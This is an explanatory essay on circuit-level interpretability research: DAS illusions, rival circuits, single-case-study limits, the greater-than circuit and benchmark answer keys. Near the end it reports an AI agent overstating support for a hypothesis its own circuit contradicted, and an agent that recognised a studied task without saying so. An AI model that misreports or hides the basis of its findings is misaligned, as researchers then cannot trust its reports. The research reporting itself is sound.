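| h₁ | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Along the diagonal, the relevant quantity is h₁ + h₂, which is 1 in the first sentence and −1 in the second. The patch has to change this sum to −1 and leave h₁ − h₂ at 1, and the only point that meets both conditions is (0, −1). So the patch uses the information in h₁ to push h₂ to a value that no sentence produces. The output changes as if the network had stored the name order along the diagonal.

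Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. Makelov's team then used DAS to look for the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, which should contain it.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
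|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that later components can't read removes most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, where the "disconnected" part is the part that the name movers' queries can't read, all three patches work. The MLP still contains an effective direction when its weights are replaced with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

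### The reply and what remains of the dispute

Several of DAS's developers responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues base their main technical objection on a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Both sides agree that h₃ carries the signal. When x is 1, replacing h₃ with its value from a run with x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. After removing the part of the h₃ direction that doesn't affect the output, the same patch raises the output only to 1.8. That is 20% of the original change, so by this test the correct direction would be illusory too.

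The 20% comes from patching along the remaining vector at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and recalculating with that length gives 5, the full effect. But patching along the misleading direction, h₁ + h₂, then also gives 5. So the test doesn't distinguish the right direction from the misleading one in this network, and the objection holds for a different reason.

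They also consider a direction that switches 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since DAS directions in their own work reached around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half is significant. That argument seems reasonable, but the example is less alarming because nobody following the usual standard for DAS would have claimed that the MLP stores the order of the names.

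The hardest question is whether the direction is really unused. The network in the two-number example can be described equally well by saying that h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ both carry the name order and that their effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and admit that calling the direction illusory depends on treating heads and MLPs as natural units. But they expect such directions in practically every MLP between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all these MLPs contained meaningful signals that happened to cancel. The result with random weights also makes their reading more plausible.

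*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a way to check for this problem. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything. In the example, the diagonal changes h₂ by −1 and the other diagonal changes it by +1, for a total of 0. If a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the rest of the state must have an opposing effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses at most of the places they tested inside language models, and most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the natural effect instead of producing the largest one. By this standard, even the successful direction in the residual stream has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

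It is less clear how often ordinary experiments go wrong in this way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network into states it doesn't normally reach. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models that were inactive on every test sentence. When they trained DAS on a pronoun task in these models, 81% to 100% of its successes ran mainly through the hidden pathways, except when the pathways were built to keep every neuron within its normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for a restricted version of DAS on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are probably underestimates, because the check can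 miss pathways that keep each neuron within its range.

The problem therefore mainly affects methods that search for an effect. Wang and colleagues patched whole heads and didn't train anything to produce a result, but many newer methods find circuits by optimisation and could exploit unused parts of a network in a similar way.

### One small network, tens of thousands of explanations

Méloux and colleagues listed every possibility instead of searching. Their small XOR network has 85 perfect circuits, and counting all the ways to read each one as logic gates gives about 45,500 explanations.

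A network with two neurons shows where multiple readings come from. Let its output be 3·ReLU(x + y) − 4·ReLU(x + y − 0.5):

| x + y | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Reading a neuron as a logic gate requires deciding which of its values count as "on". If the first neuron is on at 1 or more and the second only at 1.5, they compute OR and AND, and the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. If instead the first is on only at 2 and the second at 0.5 or more, the first computes AND and the second computes OR, but the output is still XOR, so both readings fit every input.

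Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if activation patching changed the output as the formula predicts. Both formulas they tried matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

These counts mix two kinds of ambiguity. The 85 circuits differ in where the computation happens, though some may differ only by a superfluous connection, because the researchers didn't require a circuit to be minimal. The two formulas differ in the algorithm itself, which is more serious for anyone who wants to know how the network works. Someone who wants to edit or switch off a behaviour may care more about location.

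Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so results from a network that learned only XOR may not apply to them.

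### Different circuits in a language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rival circuits in GPT-2. Their method chooses connections that keep the model's answers correct when all the others are set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

Two circuits found for the indirect object task had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Across 20 searches, the average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Other tasks gave similar results, with pairs of circuits overlapping by 5% to 11%.

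The researchers conclude that GPT-2 contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. This is open to doubt because the circuits seem to have a common core. An overlap of 96 is about twice what one would expect from random selections of this size, and 20 such selections would almost never have even one connection in common. The 20 circuits have 11 in common, and those 11 alone were enough to get more than 90% of the answers right.

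Removing the first circuit's connections cut the model's accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential or other connections interfere with the second circuit, and both possibilities count against the two circuits being separate mechanisms.

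The smallest circuit they found has just three connections, from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which lowers the logits of words it attends to. No connection in this circuit controls where the head attends, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names. In the full model, the same head mostly attends to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely. If this is how the small circuit works, it passes the test with an algorithm that the model doesn't use.

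How much the circuits overlap again depends on the test. Chen, Jin and colleagues tried another optimisation method, edge pruning, with two goals. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to score the right name above the wrong one, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied smaller groups of components more thoroughly. The models had to answer questions that take two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar), a model must first identify the main character (Simba). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In three models with 1 to 1.7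 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Replacing the activity of random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group to see whether two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, as measured by how far the right answer's logit was above the intermediate answer's. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and calls the result exploratory.

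Simple arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If each neuron lowers the margin by about 1, four neurons are enough to reverse a margin of 3, and a group of 12 contains three separate sets of four. Reversing a margin of 7 takes eight neurons, and a group of 12 can't contain two separate sets of eight. The neurons' effects did roughly add up this way. So the result depends as much on how hard it is to change an answer as on whether the model has several mechanisms.

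Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual controls without representing anything relevant. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. Their values were nearly constant across questions, and the model needed that constant signal to answer any of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a related problem with circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, where ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much.

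### The argument from rival circuits

These findings support an argument against treating a published circuit as the only explanation of a behaviour:

1. Several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in the same network can pass the usual tests.
2. If several incompatible explanations can pass a test, passing it doesn't show which one is right.
3. Researchers have supported many published circuits mainly with such tests.
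4. So a published circuit may be one of many that would have passed.

Méloux and colleagues established the first premise for very small networks. The evidence is weaker for language models, because Chen, Jin and colleagues compared lists of connections and didn't work out what algorithm each circuit uses. Circuits with different connections could still carry out compatible algorithms. The second premise is hard to dispute. The third is more true of some circuits than others. It applies to the interventions that failed to distinguish between two accounts of group multiplication, but much of the evidence for the clock and for ρ-sets comes from the weights themselves.

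Two circuits found for the same behavior could both be correct, because networks can be redundant. GPT-2's backup heads take over when the name movers are missing, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama 2 7B in which several parallel pathways write the answer at once. But if two mechanisms are redundant, one should keep working when the other is removed, and the rival circuits in GPT-2 failed that check. Redundancy also can't explain why one set of neurons has several interpretations.

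Stricter tests remove some rivals. In the two-neuron example, if we replace the first neuron's value with 2 on an input with x + y = 1, the output becomes 6 − 2 = 4, so it stays high. The first reading predicts this, since OR is still true and AND is still false. The second predicts 0, because AND is now true, so the experiment rules it out. Circuits also overlapped more when they had to match all of GPT-2's probabilities, which suggests that stricter tests narrow the options. But the two XOR formulas passed a patching test of this kind, so stricter tests don't always leave a single explanation. Choosing the simplest one doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues question whether one should dismiss a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

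Other rival explanations describe the same mechanism at two levels of detail. Both neurons in the example respond more strongly the more inputs are 1, so one could say the network counts the ones and responds only when the count is one. This description is compatible with "OR but not AND" but more detailed. Some of the 45,500 explanations may be related in this way, though Méloux and colleagues tried to prevent it by comparing only explanations of the same type.

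One can also accept the argument without being troubled by it. An explanation that correctly predicts what a network will do, and how it will respond to changes, is useful even if another explanation does equally well. Méloux and colleagues think this settles the dispute about DAS, since one side wanted to know what the network normally does and the other wanted a reliable way to control it. This works as long as the rivals make the same predictions, which the three-connection circuit and the published one probably don't. If the small circuit counts names, it should favor neither name when Mary and John each appear twice, while GPT-2 still usually chooses the right one.

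## How much a single case study can show

An explanation that is right about one network may be wrong about others. Readers often extend it to networks with different random seeds or architectures, to new inputs, or to related tasks, and each extension needs its own evidence.

### What a sample of one allows

Other seeds are the easiest to test, because anyone with a small network's training code can train more copies. Suppose a researcher draws n networks at random and the explanation fits all of them. If a share q of all such networks doesn't fit, the chance of this happening is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

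(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is poor for very small samples, so the table gives exact values:

| Networks examined, all of which fit | Share of the rest that might not fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 100 | up to 3% |

We can therefore learn almost nothing about the rest of the networks from studying one. Wu and colleagues' account of group multiplication fitted 55 of their 100 S5 networks. Someone who tested it on one of these at random would have had a 55% chance of finding a good fit, and no sign that the account failed on 45 others. Even with five networks chosen at random, there would have been about a 5% chance that it fitted all of them.

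Drawing networks at random means fixing the design, task and training settings first, choosing networks without looking at their circuits, and judging them all by the same standard. Published cases rarely meet these conditions. GPT-2 small became a standard subject because it is small, public and good at certain tasks. Researchers also choose tasks to suit the method. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers usually pick a clearly defined behaviour, which makes the circuit easier to interpret. This practice is sensible, but it favours behaviours with simple explanations.

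The limit also applies only to the population the networks came from. A hundred seeds of one design provide no evidence about another design, and there is no obvious population of designs to sample. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), concludes that the evidence for universality comes only from toy models and specific tasks, and may not carry over to larger networks.

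### Other inputs and other tasks

Inputs are easier to sample, at least when a template generates them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how much circuits vary between prompts, using 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks in five language models. For each prompt, the researchers took the 10% of heads and MLPs with the largest estimated effect, then calculated what share of them appeared for at least half of the prompts. The median share was 88.6% with one way of estimating effects and 78.4% with another.

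That is fairly consistent, but the consistency depends on the size of the parts. When the researchers used single neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs, the medians were only 3.9% and 4.5%.

The neurons were more specific to their task than the heads and MLPs were. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons. For heads and MLPs, the difference was 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on the method. So a circuit made of large parts applies to most prompts for a task partly because it also applies to other tasks.

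Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the important heads for the Colored Objects task were also important for IOI. The overlap might reflect heads that every task needs rather than a shared algorithm, but this objection is not conclusive. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs, while Merullo and colleagues counted attention heads. They also showed that changing the inhibition heads affected the mover heads as expected from the IOI circuit, which an overlap alone could not have shown.

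The circuit a researcher finds also depends on which prompts they group together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits containing 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A circuit found on prompts from one task was not faithful on another, but a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two was faithful on both. Finding a circuit that is faithful on a set of prompts therefore doesn't prove that the model handles them all the same way.

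### Which circuits get a second look

The history of revised circuits is weak evidence that most circuit explanations are wrong, because researchers don't choose which ones to re-examine at random. Doubtful or famous explanations attract more attention, and a revision is probably easier to publish than a paper confirming the original explanation.

Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 100 published explanations, 30 need revision. Researchers re-examine ten that look doubtful and find that six need revision. They publish all six revisions but only one of the four confirmations. A reader sees six revisions in seven published re-examinations, or 86%, although only 30% of all the explanations need revision. Nobody has re-examined the other 24 faulty explanations.

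A circuit explanation may have gone unrevised only because nobody has checked it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that cherry-picking and confirmation bias can make a model look better understood than it is, and both would be hard to detect without re-examination.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked a broader range of work. They had human experts and an automated evaluator run the code from 30 interpretability projects, ten written by humans and 20 by AI agents. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Many of these failures were missing packages or crashes, which don't make a finding false, but in some cases the code for a reported experiment was missing.

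The human experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for human-written projects. Rerunning published code therefore takes little time, but it can't reveal a better explanation that nobody has thought of.

### The greater-than circuit

Another well-known GPT-2 small circuit has been re-examined, with a less dramatic outcome. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The score averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

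They then used path patching with altered sentences in which the start year ended in 01, so that nearly any end year was valid. This led them to a circuit with two stages:

1. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence.
2. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the logits of later years. Those in layers 9 and 10 do most of the comparison, the one in layer 8 mainly feeds the others, and the one in layer 11 favours roughly the next 50 years.

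No single neuron in the layer 10 MLP makes the comparison, but its ten most important neurons together approximate it. The model kept 89.5% of its original score when everything outside the circuit received the altered sentences, but the score fell to −36.6% when the circuit received them and the rest of the model received the originals.

Hanna and colleagues also tried the circuit on other prompts. It retained 98.8% of performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. It retained only 67.8% on a list of rising years, but 90.3% after they added another MLP and two heads.

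The model also used the circuit in cases where a larger number is wrong. Given a sentence about a war that ended in 1732 and started in "17", it still predicted numbers above 32. The explanation doesn't cover all comparisons of numbers either. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeated 32 and used other components.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined the task with a cross-layer transcoder, a tool that other researchers introduced in 2025. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs from their inputs. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and drew an attribution graph for one sentence, in which a war begins in 1711. The graph estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

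The broad picture matched. Information flowed from the "11" to the end of the sentence, and many of the most influential features were in later layers and favoured larger numbers. But the individual features were messier than the neurons Hanna and colleagues had described:

- The most influential feature for the answer "18" strongly favoured years above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It would promote 62 even after 1790.
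- Some features worked only in a narrow range. One was active only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11.
- One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task.
- Another favoured even numbers after odd ones. It also responded to text just before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

This supports the claims about where the computation happens and what the late MLPs broadly do, but leaves the algorithm less certain. The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, a possibility Hanna and colleagues had already raised. They thought the mechanism was somewhere between memorisation and a general understanding of numbers.

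Goodfire's evidence for these differences is limited. It selected the features using a single sentence, and acknowledges that combining several might have given a cleaner circuit. It relied on attribution rather than testing the features by intervention. Some of the circuit's messiness may come from how the transcoder divides up the computation. The study again used GPT-2 small, so it can't show whether other models compare numbers this way.

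### Published circuits as answer keys

Once a few circuits were well known, researchers began using them to grade automated methods of finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC, starts at a model's output and works backwards. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from an altered prompt, and removes the connection for good if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of them in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand.

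Scoring a method against a published circuit is only as reliable as the circuit itself. Suppose a mechanism really has 100 connections, and the published circuit contains 80 of them plus 20 that don't matter. A method that finds the true mechanism would score 80%, while one that repeats the human mistakes would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues later found that the IOI circuit was missing 63 inputs that help explain the model's errors, and a method that had found those inputs in 2023 would have scored lower for including them.

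Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that their "ground truth" was not fully reliable. They also reported that ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers, finding them only at very small thresholds. Sawant and Krejčí nevertheless say in their survey that ACDC rediscovered the complete circuits for IOI and greater-than, which overstates the result for IOI.

Newer benchmarks mostly avoid using published circuits as answer keys. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores a method by the faithfulness of its circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. One score is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards finding components that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, which is 1, and it also rewards finding components that hurt performance. If faithfulness were 0.8 over half of the range and 1.2 over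 the other half, the first score would be 1, as for a perfect match, but the second would be 0.2 instead of 0.

MIB includes only one model whose correct circuit is known, and the researchers trained that model to contain a known IOI circuit. They also included two tasks that few people had studied, because repeated work on the same tasks can produce progress that doesn't generalise.

Others have adopted this approach. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition scored by the area under the curve, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses both of MIB's scores. This approach doesn't depend on old circuits, but it still depends on faithfulness, which varies with the type of ablation. Mueller and colleagues fix the altered prompt for each test prompt, which makes the comparison between methods fair, but their choice of altered prompt could still be wrong.

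IOI also remains one of the standard tasks. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuit discovery has largely stayed with these tasks because it is hard to construct suitable pairs of prompts from ordinary data.

### A model that already knows the circuit

Published answers cause a further problem when the researcher is a language model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what circuit components do. They gave it the components from six published analyses and let it design its own experiments. Its explanations agreed with the human ones fairly often.

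The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run any experiments. Claude recited the circuit, including the layer and number of each head. It correctly named all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but it listed two heads as duplicate token heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't included in that class. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task.

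To test whether the agent was just remembering, Haklay and colleagues mixed varying amounts of noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy hardly changed until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. So the agent did use the evidence, although memory may have helped it when there was less noise.

Bai and colleagues report that an AI agent replicating the IOI study concluded its evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, even though its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. They suspect that such errors may come from papers the agent has memorised.

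Some disagreements came from flaws in the answer key. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that gave the published label would have scored a point for a doubtful description.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of attention heads without comparing them to human groupings. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On IOI, groupings that did well on this test also tended to match the human ones in GPT-2 small, but there was practically no relationship in Pythia-160M, so the test can't yet replace human judgement.

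### Whether hand-built case studies are still worth doing

Many researchers doubt that the field can keep doing case studies by hand, though few argue that such studies are worthless. Conmy and colleagues argued in 2023 that automation may be necessary to reach the large models people use. They automated the search for connections and left the interpretation to humans. By 2026, Haklay and colleagues were trying to automate the interpretation too, because they see human expertise as a bottleneck. Goodfire likewise says an advantage of transcoders is that they find relevant structure without the "elegant but labor-intensive" interventions of the original greater-than study.

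Goodfire chose the greater-than task because researchers had already worked out its circuit by hand. Researchers need to test new tools on cases where they know roughly what to expect. They can build networks that contain a known circuit, but these may not resemble trained networks. This is a good reason to want some careful case studies, though not an unlimited number.

Others are more concerned with what researchers claim. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* concludes that circuit discovery can be useful, but showing that a circuit is necessary for a task doesn't show that it is consistent, or specific to that task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka still consider the field promising, but want standard evaluations because individual successes are not enough to demonstrate understanding. Hanna and colleagues defend their study as groundwork and call for tests on larger models and more varied tasks.

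Hand-built case studies are easiest to justify for the most important models, as Olah and colleagues suggested, and GPT-2 small is no longer one of those models. For a model like this, researchers would probably learn more from checking an existing explanation on new prompts or in a second model than from explaining another behaviour for the first time.
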